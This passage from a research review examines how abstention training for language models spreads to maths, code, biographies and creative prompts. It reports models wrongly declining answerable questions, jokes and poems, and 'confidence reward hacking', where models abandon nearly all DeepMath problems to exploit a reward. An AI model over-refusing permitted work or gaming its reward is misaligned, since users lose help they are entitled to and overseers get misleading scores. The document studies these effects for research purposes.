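Wang and colleagues recommend that developers put an explicit instruction to abstain in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. This may restore abstention, but it can also cause a lot of false abstention. When Wu and colleagues gave the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B a general instruction to abstain, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 29% to 76%, and the share of answerable ones rose from about 9% to 58%. The proportion of correct decisions barely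 changed, from 60% to 59%. In another test, an agent explored a simulated home before answering. With more detailed instructions about when to abstain, it declined nearly every question, answerable or not.

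## Mathematics, reasoning and code

A model can fail a maths problem even if it has learned every fact the problem requires, because it can make an error at any step. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, with independent errors, it reaches the right answer only about 74% of the time. When it fails this way, a second attempt may well succeed.

Many problems are therefore neither known nor unknown. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, sorted the problems in BigMath, a large maths collection, by how often Llama-3.1-8B had solved each one. The model had solved problems in the hardest third less than 19% of the time and problems in the easiest third more than 76% of the time. The remaining third fell between those rates, but refusal-aware tuning would still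 have to label each of those problems as either known or unknown.

Working on a problem also gives a model evidence about its answer that recalling a fact doesn't. The model can substitute its answer back into an equation, or trace what a program does with a sample input. The best time to decline is therefore often after an attempt.

A bare "I don't know" may not count as a good response to a faulty problem. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, includes questions with contradictions or missing assumptions. To get credit, a model must point out that the question has no well-defined answer as written. Graders mark a refusal wrong if it doesn't engage with the mathematics.

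### Why a maths score falls after tuning

Suppose a 300-litre tank is one third full, a tap adds 12 litres a minute and a leak loses 2. The tank fills in 20 minutes. A model that could solve this before tuning might now fail in any of these ways:

| Cause | Reply | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Declining | "I don't know." | Count the declines, then make the model answer anyway |
| Answering too tersely | "25 minutes." | Compare the length of replies before and after tuning |
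| Reasoning error | "There are 200 litres to add. The tank gains 12 + 2 = 14 litres a minute, so it takes about 14 minutes." | Read the working |

Terse answers are a problem because a language model does much of its calculation in the text it writes. Each step becomes part of the input for the next. A model that states its answer immediately has no intermediate results to build on. It may also omit the format that a grading program requires and lose credit for a right answer.

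All three causes lower the share of right answers, which is often the only figure a benchmark reports, but only declining is abstention. The causes can also combine, since a model that has stopped writing out its working may become unsure of its answers and therefore decline.

### A direct test on school maths

Few studies train a model to abstain on short factual questions alone and then count how often it declines maths problems, and even fewer do this for code or general reasoning tests. Wei and colleagues used several methods to train models on CRAG, a set of factual questions designed for systems that search the web, and then counted how often the models declined maths problems from GSM8K.

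The table gives percentages. The CRAG column shows the lowest and highest abstention rates across two models, each tested with and without retrieved documents.

| Training on CRAG | CRAG, declined | GSM8K, right | GSM8K, wrong | GSM8K, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 8–21 | 83.0 | 16.3 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 16.3 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning, answer replaced | 17–64 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 91.3 |
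| "I don't know" labels with the model's own reasoning | 6–23 | 79.5 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| Three-way reward | 24–66 | 84.6 | 12.7 | 2.7 |

After R-Tuning, the model declined a larger share of the maths problems than either model had declined on the CRAG questions. The original model solved 83.0% of the maths problems, so even if it solved every problem that the tuned model answered, it must also have solved at least 81% of those that the tuned model declined. Measured against the original model, the tuned model's collateral abstention was therefore very high.

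But ordinary fine-tuning, which never taught the model to abstain, reduced the number of right answers almost as much as R-Tuning did. Both methods train the model to produce the reference answer without any working. If R-Tuning reduced the model's ability as much as ordinary fine-tuning did, the tuned model would have got most of the declined problems wrong. It would then have been mostly justified in declining them, given its own ability, though not given the original model's.

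The fourth row supports this explanation. For that version, Wei and colleagues used responses that the model had written itself, including its reasoning. They chose responses that ended in the right answer, or in "I don't know" if the question was beyond the model. The model kept nearly all its ability at maths. This suggests that the bare answers caused most of the harm, but the training also hardly changed how often the models declined CRAG questions, so there was little new caution that could spread to maths.

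The three-way reward is a better test of whether caution spreads. It raised abstention by 16 to 45 percentage points on CRAG, depending on the set-up, but by only 2 points on GSM8K, so the model didn't carry over a fixed rate of abstention. On GSM8K, right answers rose by 1.6 points and wrong answers fell by 3.6.

Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to recognize gaps in knowledge generalizes beyond factual questions. The result is good evidence that this training did little harm to performance on school maths, but weaker evidence that the ability carried over. Even if every decline was warranted, the model declined only 18% of the problems it failed to solve. By contrast, a Llama model trained this way declined 84.5% of a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer. Wei and colleagues don't report which maths problems the model declined or which of their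 models they tested.

The prompt may matter too. The prompts listed in the paper include instructions to reason step by step and to answer "I don't know" if uncertain. If the maths test left out the second instruction, the low rate of declining would be less surprising, since Wang and colleagues found that trained abstention disappeared without such an instruction.

### Short answers without abstention

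We need a model trained on short factual answers without any abstention to measure how much damage those answers do on their own. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each on new facts. They trained each model separately on 9,600 questions about energy and engineering and on 9,600 about recent biomedical research. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, or word pieces, compared with about 340 for the original models' answers to general instructions.

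The tests covered following instructions (IFEval), competition maths (MATH-500), difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), Python programming (HumanEval+) and multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU). The table shows averages over the six combinations of model and subject. The last column shows the result of the remedy described below.

| Test | Median words before | Median words after | Change in score | Change with the remedy |
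|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 190 | 20 | −44.9 | −2.6 |
| MATH-500 | 242 | 42 | −28.0 | −0.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 122 | 54 | −36.0 | −0.7 |
| HumanEval+ | 46 | 23 | −30.5 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | none written | none written | −0.4 | −1.3 |

Scores fell by an average of 35 points on the four tests that required a written answer. The score barely changed on MMLU, where Shi and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options, so the model didn't have to write anything. A study that checked for side effects only this way would miss nearly all the damage.

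Part of the loss came from formatting. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of answers that the grading program couldn't extract rose from 6% to 45%, and some of those answers may have been right. One IFEval prompt asked for a letter, all in lowercase, encouraging a friend to vote. The original model wrote a 155-word letter, but after tuning it wrote a single eight-word sentence containing a capital letter.

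Across 60 tuned models, those whose answers shrank more tended to lose more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.81 on MATH-500 and 0.84 on BIG-Bench Hard. Answer length doesn't fully explain the loss, since one version kept its original answer length on MATH-500 and still lost 4.3 points.

The remedy uses the original model's responses to 9,600 general instructions, saved before tuning. The instructions cover maths, code, translation, academic tasks and following directions. Each training batch is half new facts and half saved responses. On the saved responses, training penalises the tuned model whenever its next-token probabilities differ from the original's.

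This cut the average decline across all five tests from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts roughly as well as before. Applying the same kind of penalty only to the short factual answers helped much less, and MATH-500 scores still fell by 12.7 points. The training apparently has to include some long worked answers to preserve the models' ability to produce them.

Training a small set of added parameters, instead of updating the whole model, also reduced the damage. The average decline was 13.7 points, but the models learned only about a third as many of the new facts. This could help explain why Zhu and colleagues' multiple-choice training, which also trained a small set of added parameters, did less damage than their trivia training.

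Shi and colleagues didn't train models to abstain, so their results don't show whether replaying old responses would stop abstention from spreading to other tasks. It might, since the model would keep training on full answers to maths and coding prompts. Replay might also weaken the abstention that researchers want, particularly if the saved responses include confident guesses. The instructions they replayed were also similar to their test tasks, so replay may protect other skills less well.

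"I don't know" is shorter than most factual answers, so a fall in maths scores after refusal-aware tuning may come from training on short answers rather than from learning to abstain. Checking this requires a comparison with a model trained on the same questions without abstention. Wei and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning provides one, and the R-Tuning result would be misleading without it.

### Training on ordinary text

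Some researchers use broader material than question sets to teach models to abstain. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) added an "I don't know" token to a model's vocabulary and continued its pre-training on ordinary text. Whenever the model's top choice for the next token was wrong, they moved part of the training target from the correct token to the new one.

The amount moved depends on how far the model was from being right:

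λ = ½ × (1 − probability of the correct token ÷ probability of the model's top choice)

If the correct token has a probability of 10% and the top choice has 40%, λ is 0.375. The target then puts 62.5% on the correct token and 37.5% on "I don't know". When the model's top choice is correct, λ is zero, and a further penalty discourages the model from giving any probability to "I don't know". Without these safeguards, the model learned to put most of its probability on "I don't know" everywhere.

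The training raised the open model Mistral-7B's accuracy on the TriviaQA questions it attempted from 52.0% to 72.5%, without reducing the number of correct answers. On PopQA, which asks about both well-known and obscure subjects, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but the model gave about two fifths fewer correct answers.

Cohen and colleagues also included GSM8K in a group of six benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, but they report only the average, so the effect on maths alone is unknown. The share of the model's given answers that were correct rose from 28.2% to 48.8%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 28.2% to 20.8%. The model therefore lost about a quarter of its correct answers. Setting a confidence cut-off for the original model gave nearly the same result, with 45.0% of given answers correct and 18.5% of all questions answered correctly.

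This method could have a particular problem with worked solutions. A sentence in a proof might begin with "So", "Therefore" or "Hence", and a model that picks a different word from the training text doesn't lack knowledge. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about the next token may not always be meaningful, and suggest applying the method only to tokens such as names.

The researchers also tested whether the model could still summarize documents. Its summaries overlapped with reference summaries almost as much as before, with scores falling from 17.5 to 17.2, 14.1 to 14.0 and 37.2 to 36.9 on three datasets. But the researchers ignored the "I don't know" token while generating the summaries, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have declined to write them.

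### Training on conversations

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports the most reassuring results for maths and code. Its training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and were selected because the responses contained checkable facts. A second language model checked each response against documents found on the web, and the reward was 1 if it found no contradictions and 0 if it found any.

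"I don't know" and short, vague answers both earn the full reward because they contradict nothing. To limit this, the training also penalizes the model for moving its probabilities away from those of the original model. With a weak penalty, the model began to write overly short, uninformative responses. Making the penalty three times stronger prevented this.

The method reduced wrong answers to short questions when the prompt allowed abstention. Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 82.2% to 46.6% on PopQA and from 55.1% to 37.3% on GPQA.

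Scores on other tasks hardly changed:

| Test | Skill | Qwen3-8B before | After | Qwen3-4B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths | 92.8 | 93.4 | 91.1 | 90.7 |
| Minerva | Harder maths and science | 80.7 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 83.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning | 62.4 | 66.4 | 60.9 | 58.5 |
| HumanEval | Code | 83.5 | 86.1 | 85.5 | 84.6 |
| MBPP | Code | 67.4 | 67.6 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
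| AlpacaEval | Open-ended responses | 54.7 | 53.9 | 41.7 | 43.0 |
| ArenaHard | Open-ended responses | 18.7 | 17.9 | 12.6 | 12.5 |

These results rule out widespread false abstention on school maths. The larger model solved 93.4% of GSM8K, so it can't have declined more than 6.6% of the problems. On MBPP it could have declined up to 32%, but it would otherwise have solved few of those, because its score didn't fall.

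The scores can't show whether useful abstention spread to these tasks, because the share of right answers would have stayed the same if the model had started to say "I don't know" instead of giving wrong solutions. The paper doesn't report how often the model declined to answer on maths or code. On PopQA, the researchers also told the model to make its best guess, and it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, which shows that it had kept its knowledge. Testing it on maths in the same two ways, first inviting abstention and then forbidding it, would show whether it had learned to recognize problems it couldn't solve.

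The design also made a good result more likely, because the researchers stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. A run that began to damage maths or code therefore wouldn't have continued for long. In the reported models, no score fell by more than 5% in relative terms. Because the training used varied conversations that call for longer replies, the results provide little evidence about training on short factual questions alone.

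Open-ended writing was more sensitive to the choice of reward. Rewarding the share of claims that the documents supported instead lowered Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 54.7 to 42.2, but its GSM8K score only from 92.8 to 92.2. The model trained this way tended to make safe but uninformative general statements. With the all-or-nothing reward, biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had mostly removed errors, much as a good partial abstention would.

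### Abstention learned on maths itself

A model may also decline maths problems because its maths training rewarded it for doing so. Tan and colleagues trained small models to answer questions and state their confidence, with rewards that depended on both. Two of the rewards led Qwen3-4B to abstain on about 99% of the problems in DeepMath, a set of difficult maths questions, even though this training included no trivia.

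This can happen under Brier-2, one of the rewards. The model states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and receives 1 − 2(1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −2*c*² for a wrong one. If its true chance of success is *p* and it states *c* = *p*, its expected reward is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below one half. A reply of "Unknown" with zero confidence counts as wrong but scores 0, so the model does better by giving up on those problems.

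Brier-1 halves the penalty for badly judged confidence, so an honest attempt earns *p*² on average, which is never negative. Log-1 instead gives 1 + ln *c* for a right answer and ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, so an honest attempt beats giving up only if the model has at least a 65% chance of success.

| Chance of solving the problem | Give up with zero confidence | Try, Brier-1 | Try, Brier-2 | Try, Log-1 |
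|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Tan and colleagues want the model to try every problem, so they call giving up under these rewards "confidence reward hacking". Whether giving up is a fault depends on the aim, since Brier-2 sets the same threshold for it as the three-way reward, one half.

In practice, the models didn't keep to these thresholds. The next table shows the percentage of easy, medium and hard questions that Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly after training with each reward. For the last column, Tan and colleagues used HotpotQA questions with some of the supporting text removed.

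| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA with text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 95 / 75 / 32 | 53 / 39 / 42 | 63 / 43 / 21 |
| Brier-1 | 95 / 75 / 31 | 51 / 38 / 40 | 63 / 42 / 20 |
| Brier-2 | 95 / 75 / 32 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 23 / 10 |
| Log-1 | 94 / 70 / 27 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 2 |

With Brier-2, the model abstained selectively on HotpotQA, losing 16% of its correct answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. On DeepMath it lost nearly all of its correct answers, probably including many to problems it could have solved reliably. On BigMath it kept attempting even hard problems, although it solved only about a third of them and would have scored higher by abstaining on many.

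The average success rate seems to explain much of this. With the reward for right answers only, the model solved about two thirds of BigMath, which is above the break-even point for both Brier-2 and Log-1. On DeepMath it solved less than half, which is below both. A model that treated all problems alike would therefore do better to attempt every BigMath problem and abstain on every DeepMath problem, which is close to what happened. Bottman and Oblomkov's penalty experiment on GSM8K followed the same pattern.

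Changing the reward to Brier-1 prevented the collapse. So did a version of the logarithmic reward with less than a fifth of the weight on confidence, which kept DeepMath scores at 53%, 41% and 43%. A reward that combined features of the two kinds also removes the incentive to give up, but it reached only 33%, 23% and 29%.

Researchers can also deliberately teach models to abstain on maths. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) describes sampling several solutions to each problem, including problems from AIME, a difficult school competition. If none is right, the training target is the highest difficulty level followed by "NA", with no attempt at a solution, so the model learns to give up before doing any working. If its training also included trivia, a high rate of declining on maths would not show whether the caution came from the trivia, unless researchers also tested a version trained without the maths.

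## Long-form and creative writing

A trivia answer or a maths result is right or wrong as a whole, so a model can make one decision about whether to give it. A biography may contain dozens of claims, and the model usually knows some of them. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897. A model could be sure of her nationality, her profession and the year, but not of the day. Declining to write the biography, or deleting the sentence, would discard the facts the model was sure of.

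Their alternative is to make doubtful claims vaguer. The model writes a full draft, splits it into single claims and rates its confidence in each. For every claim rated below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, which for Earhart might run from "born in July 1897" to "born in the 1890s". It keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, or drops the claim if none does, and then rewrites the remaining claims as readable prose. Across five models and two sets of factual writing prompts, this balanced errors against lost information better than deleting doubtful claims did, by up to 36% on a measure that covers the whole range of thresholds.

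The method requires no abstention training, but it only works if the model can identify its doubtful claims. Training on short questions does not train a model to keep part of an answer, because each target is either an answer or "I don't know".

### A fallback for unfamiliar topics

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model can't learn the right answers to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data, it can still reduce its training error by learning what responses to such questions usually look like. It then imitates those responses when a new question is unfamiliar.

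One experiment compared three versions of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on TriviaQA. The first was trained only on correct answers, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it did so more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained with just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

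If the same fallback applied to longer requests, a model trained on trivia would decline to write about people it had little information about. The experiment didn't test this, because the test questions came from the same source as the training questions. Kang and colleagues considered how to extend the method to long answers and concluded that a blanket "I don't know" label wouldn't work. A good target would have to omit unfamiliar details and keep familiar ones, and such targets take a lot of work to write.

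They used reinforcement learning instead, on biographies and plot summaries. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict a response's score, which was +2 for each correct claim and −3 for each incorrect one. Including a claim raises the expected score if the claim is more than 60% likely to be right, and the decision is separate for each claim.

The reward model also couldn't verify every fact. A version trained on GPT-3.5 responses had been given high scores for facts it couldn't verify, so it overrated unfamiliar claims. A second version, trained on Llama 2's own responses, was less prone to this. Ordinary fine-tuning produced biographies in which 47% of the facts were true, compared with 53% using the first reward model and 64% using the second. For plot summaries, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The second reward model reduced the number of false facts without reducing the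 number of true ones. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the model with ordinary fine-tuning invented a yellow dog who lived with a boy called Jimmy, while the one trained with the second reward model said only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets. This was partial abstention, but the model learned it from training on long-form writing rather than short questions.

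### Did caution spread from trivia to biographies?

Wang and colleagues, whose model stopped abstaining when the prompt no longer mentioned abstention, make the most direct claim that caution learned on short questions generalized to long-form writing. They trained Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, an open model from Xiaomi, with reinforcement learning, then asked them for 100 biographies from *FActScore* (2023), a widely used test that splits a text into single claims and checks each against a source. Qwen declined about 30% of the requests and MiMo about 20%.

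However, the training also included long-form writing. The short questions came from TriviaQA and collections of maths problems, a quarter of which were unanswerable. One set of long-form questions covered 2,000 web documents, which the model could read. For another set, Wang and colleagues took trivia questions that MiMo got right only some of the time and had a language model turn them into open-ended ones. In their example, a question about who won the 2008 Wimbledon men's final becomes a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain his nickname, which is very close to asking for a biography.

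The rewards for long-form answers also encouraged models to decline. A long answer earned 1 if a judging model found every claim in it supported, and 0 otherwise. It lost up to 0.2 for thin content and another 0.2 for formatting faults. "I don't know" contains no factual claim, and the judge was instructed that disclaimers need no support. If the judge followed those instructions and applied the full penalty for thin content, declining would have earned 0.8.

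| Response | Reward on a short question | Reward on a long-form question |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and detailed if long | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, or detailed with one unsupported claim | 0 | 0 |

On a short question, the model should therefore answer if it is more than 10% likely to be right. On a long-form question, a detailed answer is better than declining only if there is more than an 80% chance that every claim in it is supported. Qwen's biographies contained 16.6 claims on average before training. If errors were independent, each claim would have to be about 98.7% likely to be right, but only 28.7% of them were right. The long-form reward is therefore enough to explain why the model learned to decline biographies. A brief answer containing one safe claim would earn 0.8, the same as declining. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes a similar all-or-nothing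 reward, but with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Wang and colleagues left out that penalty.

The accuracy measure shares the reward's flaw of counting a response with no claims as correct. Qwen's accuracy on the biographies rose from 5.0% to 44.2%. If all the declined requests counted as correct, they make up about 30 points of that 44.2%, and Qwen wrote a flawless biography for only about 14% of the requests. MiMo's accuracy rose from 1.0% to 21.2% in its better version, and declined requests could account for nearly all of that gain.

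The table shows the averages per request, counting a declined request as having no claims. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were supported gives a measure that a model can't inflate by declining requests. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of each model, one with the judge seeing the final answer and the other with the judge seeing a summary of the model's reasoning.

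| Model | Version | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | Before training | 3.8 | 15.9 |
| MiMo-7B | Judged on the answer | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| MiMo-7B | Judged on the summary | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Judged on the answer | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Judged on the summary | 6.1 | 1.9 |

The last version made more supported claims than the original model and a sixth as many unsupported ones, so it had become more selective as well as more cautious. The other three trained versions made 17% to 43% fewer supported claims than the original.

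The effect on competition maths was mixed. Among the versions judged on the summary, MiMo rose from 49.2% to 65.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 39.2% to 52.5% on the 2025 AIME, while Qwen stayed at 62.5% in 2024 and slipped from 50.0% to 47.5% in 2025. The Qwen version judged on its answers did worse, at 55.0% in 2024 and 43.3% in 2025. Wang and colleagues suspect that their maths data was of lower quality than the data in Qwen's original training. They don't report how many of these problems the models declined, but the training rewarded declining unanswerable maths problems, so false abstention could explain part of Qwen's loss.

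Testing whether caution spreads from short questions to biographies requires training on short questions alone. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) comes close with its test of KnowRL, whose reward suits short questions with a known answer. The reward is +2 for a right answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the model should answer only if it is more than two thirds likely to be right. After KnowRL training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's biographies grew from 27.6 to 29.8 claims, and the average share of supported claims fell from 35% to 28%. But the model hardly became more cautious on short questions either. It abstained on 82.2% of a set of obscure factual questions, compared with 81.2% before training, so there was little added caution that could have spread to biographies.

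A follow-up paper, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), trained models without short questions. One of its rewards was 1 if every sentence in a response was supported and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the share of Qwen3-4B's biographies that were fully supported fell from about 10% to below 1%. This suggests the model did not learn to decline many of them, because an "I don't know" has no unsupported sentences and would have raised the share. The result is consistent with the short questions having caused the caution in the earlier experiment, but the comparison isn't clean because the new training also penalized very short answers, which would discourage declining.

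### Abstention taught on general instructions

*Stick to What You Know* describes Recall Rewrite, a version of refusal-aware tuning for answers of any length. The method starts with 3,467 prompts and human-written responses from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations on many subjects. GPT-5-mini splits each response into claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The model to be tuned then answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a matching answer and no more than two get a contradictory one. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the response without the unknown claims.

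One original response included the claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen3-4B's base model answered 27% all ten times, so the rewritten response explains what dark matter is and leaves out the percentage. Most of the training data teaches partial abstention like this. In 302 cases, or about 9%, GPT-5-mini judged that too little was left and replaced the whole response with a statement that the model has insufficient information.

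The researchers compared the resulting model with one given ordinary fine-tuning on the original responses. They asked both to write 500 biographies and to describe 500 varied subjects from a test called WildHalu.

| | Biographies, ordinary | Biographies, Recall Rewrite | WildHalu, ordinary | WildHalu, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests declined | 4 | 252 | 2 | 55 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 | 8,059 | 6,157 |
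| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% | 76.6% | 84.2% |

The model declined to write half of the biographies and gave half as many supported claims. OLMo 3 7B, another open model, declined 120 biographies instead of 3 and gave 30% fewer supported claims.

An appendix to the paper compares the two versions person by person, including on the 252 biographies that the Recall Rewrite model declined to write. The ordinary model wrote 248 of these, and in 224 of them fewer than 40% of the claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent contest, and 21 of the 22 claims in that biography were false. The ordinary model did well on only one of the 248, the biography of the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

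On WildHalu, the model was worse at choosing which requests to decline. For eight of the 55 requests it declined, at least 70% of the ordinary model's claims were true. One of the eight was about Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, and all 21 of the ordinary model's claims were correct.

Even in well-chosen cases, declining loses some true claims. The paper's totals imply that the ordinary model's versions of the 248 biographies contained about 6 true claims and 21 false ones each. Declining removed them all, whereas an ideal partial answer would have kept the six true ones. Those six may be less valuable than they seem, because the automatic fact-checker sometimes counted generic statements as true even when the model had invented the person.

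For the other 248 people, both versions wrote a biography. The average number of true claims per biography fell from 14.7 to 10.3, and false claims fell from 15.6 to 8.0. Recall Rewrite therefore removed false claims at a higher rate than true ones, but about 44% of the remaining claims were still false.

The examples of declining don't explain this caution on their own. In another experiment, the researchers kept all 302 of them and varied the factual claims in the remaining responses. The tuned model declined 214 biographies when those responses contained only known claims, 13 when half of the claims were unknown, and 4 when all of them were. This fits Kang and colleagues' explanation that a model trained on many confident statements about things unknown to it will fall back on confident statements. The number of examples of declining also mattered, since with the usual rewriting but only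 100 such examples, the model declined 66 biographies.

The training prompts included some short factual questions, mixed with many other kinds of request. One question asked for the capital of Poland in 1640. Another asked which song some lyrics came from, and its rewritten response was a refusal. The results show that abstention taught on general instructions can transfer selectively to biographies, but not whether abstention taught on trivia alone would do the same.

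### How factuality scores treat declined requests

There is no standard way to score a declined request in factual writing. As originally defined, *FActScore* is the average share of supported claims in the responses a model does give. A model could raise its score by abstaining too often or stating fewer facts, according to the paper that introduced the metric. *Stick to What You Know* instead counts a declined request as fully supported, while Amatya and colleagues give zero to any response without claims.

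The choice of rule can reverse a result. The table shows the scores reported for the 500 biographies, then the scores under the other two rules.

| A declined request counts as | Ordinary fine-tuning | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 34.1% | 76.4% |
| Nothing, and drops out of the average | 33.6% | 52.4% |
| Zero | 33.3% | 26.0% |

Recall Rewrite looks more than twice as good as ordinary fine-tuning under the first rule and clearly worse under the third. The second rule favors a model that declines the hardest half of the requests, because that model is marked only on the easier half. On the 248 people both models wrote about, 49% of the ordinary model's claims were true, compared with 56% of Recall Rewrite's. That is an improvement, but a much smaller one than the rise from 34.1% to 76.4%. According to the paper, the higher score reflects a more conservative policy rather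 than better writing at the same level of coverage.

A model can give responses that contain no claims without abstaining. Amatya and colleagues also retrained FAITH, Dong and colleagues' method of telling a model how well it knows each answer. The resulting model never abstained on the obscure factual questions, but it replied to long-form prompts with a word or a short sentence. On one set of prompts, its responses averaged 0.1 claims, and its precision was 10.1% if responses without claims scored zero and 78.1% if they were excluded. Training on short answers had almost eliminated the model's long-form writing without making it decline anything, the same kind of damage Shi and colleagues found in maths and code.

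Researchers can avoid most of these problems by reporting how many requests the model declined, along with the number of true and false claims per request. They also need to look at the declined requests. In tests for *FactBench* (2024), the older model Gemini 1.5 Pro declined nearly 10% of the hardest prompts, and the researchers judged that a quarter of its refusals had no valid reason. Many of those refusals were about legal or ethical risk or the danger of spreading misinformation, so they weren't all abstentions in the sense used here.

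### Jokes, poems and essays

The Recall Rewrite model also declined some creative requests. IFEval contains 541 prompts with conditions that a program can check. The model began its response to 30 of them by saying that it had insufficient information, which the ordinary model never did. Most of the 30 asked for jokes, poems, riddles, raps or opinions, such as a short joke about a man who works at the IRS. The ordinary model met the conditions on 66.7% of these 30 prompts, and the Recall Rewrite model on 13.3%. On the prompts where the Recall Rewrite model used no phrase of refusal, both models met the conditions about 56% of the time.

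Declining a request for a joke is clearly collateral abstention by the standard applied earlier to the autumn poem, but some of the 30 cases are less clear. One prompt asked for an essay on the 2000 American presidential election, and the ordinary model's essay wrongly called George W. Bush the incumbent. IFEval gave the essay full credit because it checks only the format.

The model was trained directly to decline some creative requests and seems to have extended this to others, so caution about facts did not spread to jokes without encouragement. The 302 training examples of declining included replies to "Tell me a funny joke!" and to a request to draw a cat in a hat using text characters. GPT-5-mini had removed factual claims from responses, and a response was replaced with a refusal when it judged that too little was left. It had removed at most a quarter of the claims in 114 of the 302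 cases, and none in seven, one of which was a logic puzzle: if all pizzas are food and I have eaten no food today, have I eaten any pizza? The researchers suggest never replacing a response from which no claim was removed.

The same model didn't decline any of the 1,319 school maths problems in GSM8K, but its score fell from 83.6% to 81.3% because of ordinary mistakes. For example, when asked for the total cost of a $15 pizza delivery plus a tip of one fifth, it gave only the $3 tip. The researchers attributed the drop to variation between training runs, and other versions trained on the same prompts scored between 78.2% and 82.6%.

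The result for code is harder to interpret. Nearly a third of the 302 examples replaced a response that contained code, yet the model's score on HumanEval+ didn't fall. That test gave credit for a problem if any of ten attempts passed, so the model could have declined several times without lowering its score.

Training only for factual support can also harm creative writing. In the 2026 follow-up, Wang and colleagues had a judge compare the models' responses to creative prompts with a fixed competitor's. After training with the reward for fully supported responses, Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 20.8% to 10.8%, and a DeepSeek model's fell from 4.6% to 1.6%. They don't report how often the models declined the creative prompts. The training may have just made the models write less, since the DeepSeek model's responses became much shorter within a few steps in early runs.

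Rewarding content as well as support reversed the loss. For each training prompt, Wang and colleagues wrote a checklist of points a good answer should cover. In the combined reward, full support was worth 0.5, the checklist up to 0.4, and beating the original model's answer 0.1. Qwen's creative win rate rose to 29.2%, and the share of its factual responses that were fully supported rose from 21.4% to 27.3%. Rewarding the checklist alone raised the win rate further, to 37.6%, but more than halved the share of fully supported responses. Without a separate penalty on short answers, a bare "I don't know" would still score 0.5 under the combined reward, as much as a complete answer with one unsupported sentence.

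An older study shows why a drop in quality shouldn't automatically count as abstention. In *Defining Boundaries*, Zhang, Xu and Cai (2024) taught LLaMA2-7b to decline tasks that a text-only model can't do, such as dusting a bookshelf. They found that such tasks made up about 7.5% of a general instruction set and replaced the responses to them with refusals. The tuned model declined 73.5% of impossible tasks, up from 13.0% with ordinary tuning. On ordinary instructions, its win rate against a chat version of LLaMA2-7b fell from 55.1% to 44.3%.

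The model declined 8.1% of ordinary instructions, up from 7.0%, which can explain little of that loss. In another version, they kept the original responses and added new impossible tasks with refusals. That model declined 6.5% of ordinary instructions, slightly below the original 7.0%, but its win rate still fell to 43.2%. Their keyword search for refusals may have missed some, but most of the damage was probably in the answers the models did give.

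## Abstention taught on unsolvable problems and tested on facts

Researchers have also run the experiment in the other direction, training a model to decline maths problems that lack necessary information and then testing it on factual questions. If abstention is one general skill, it should carry over this way too.

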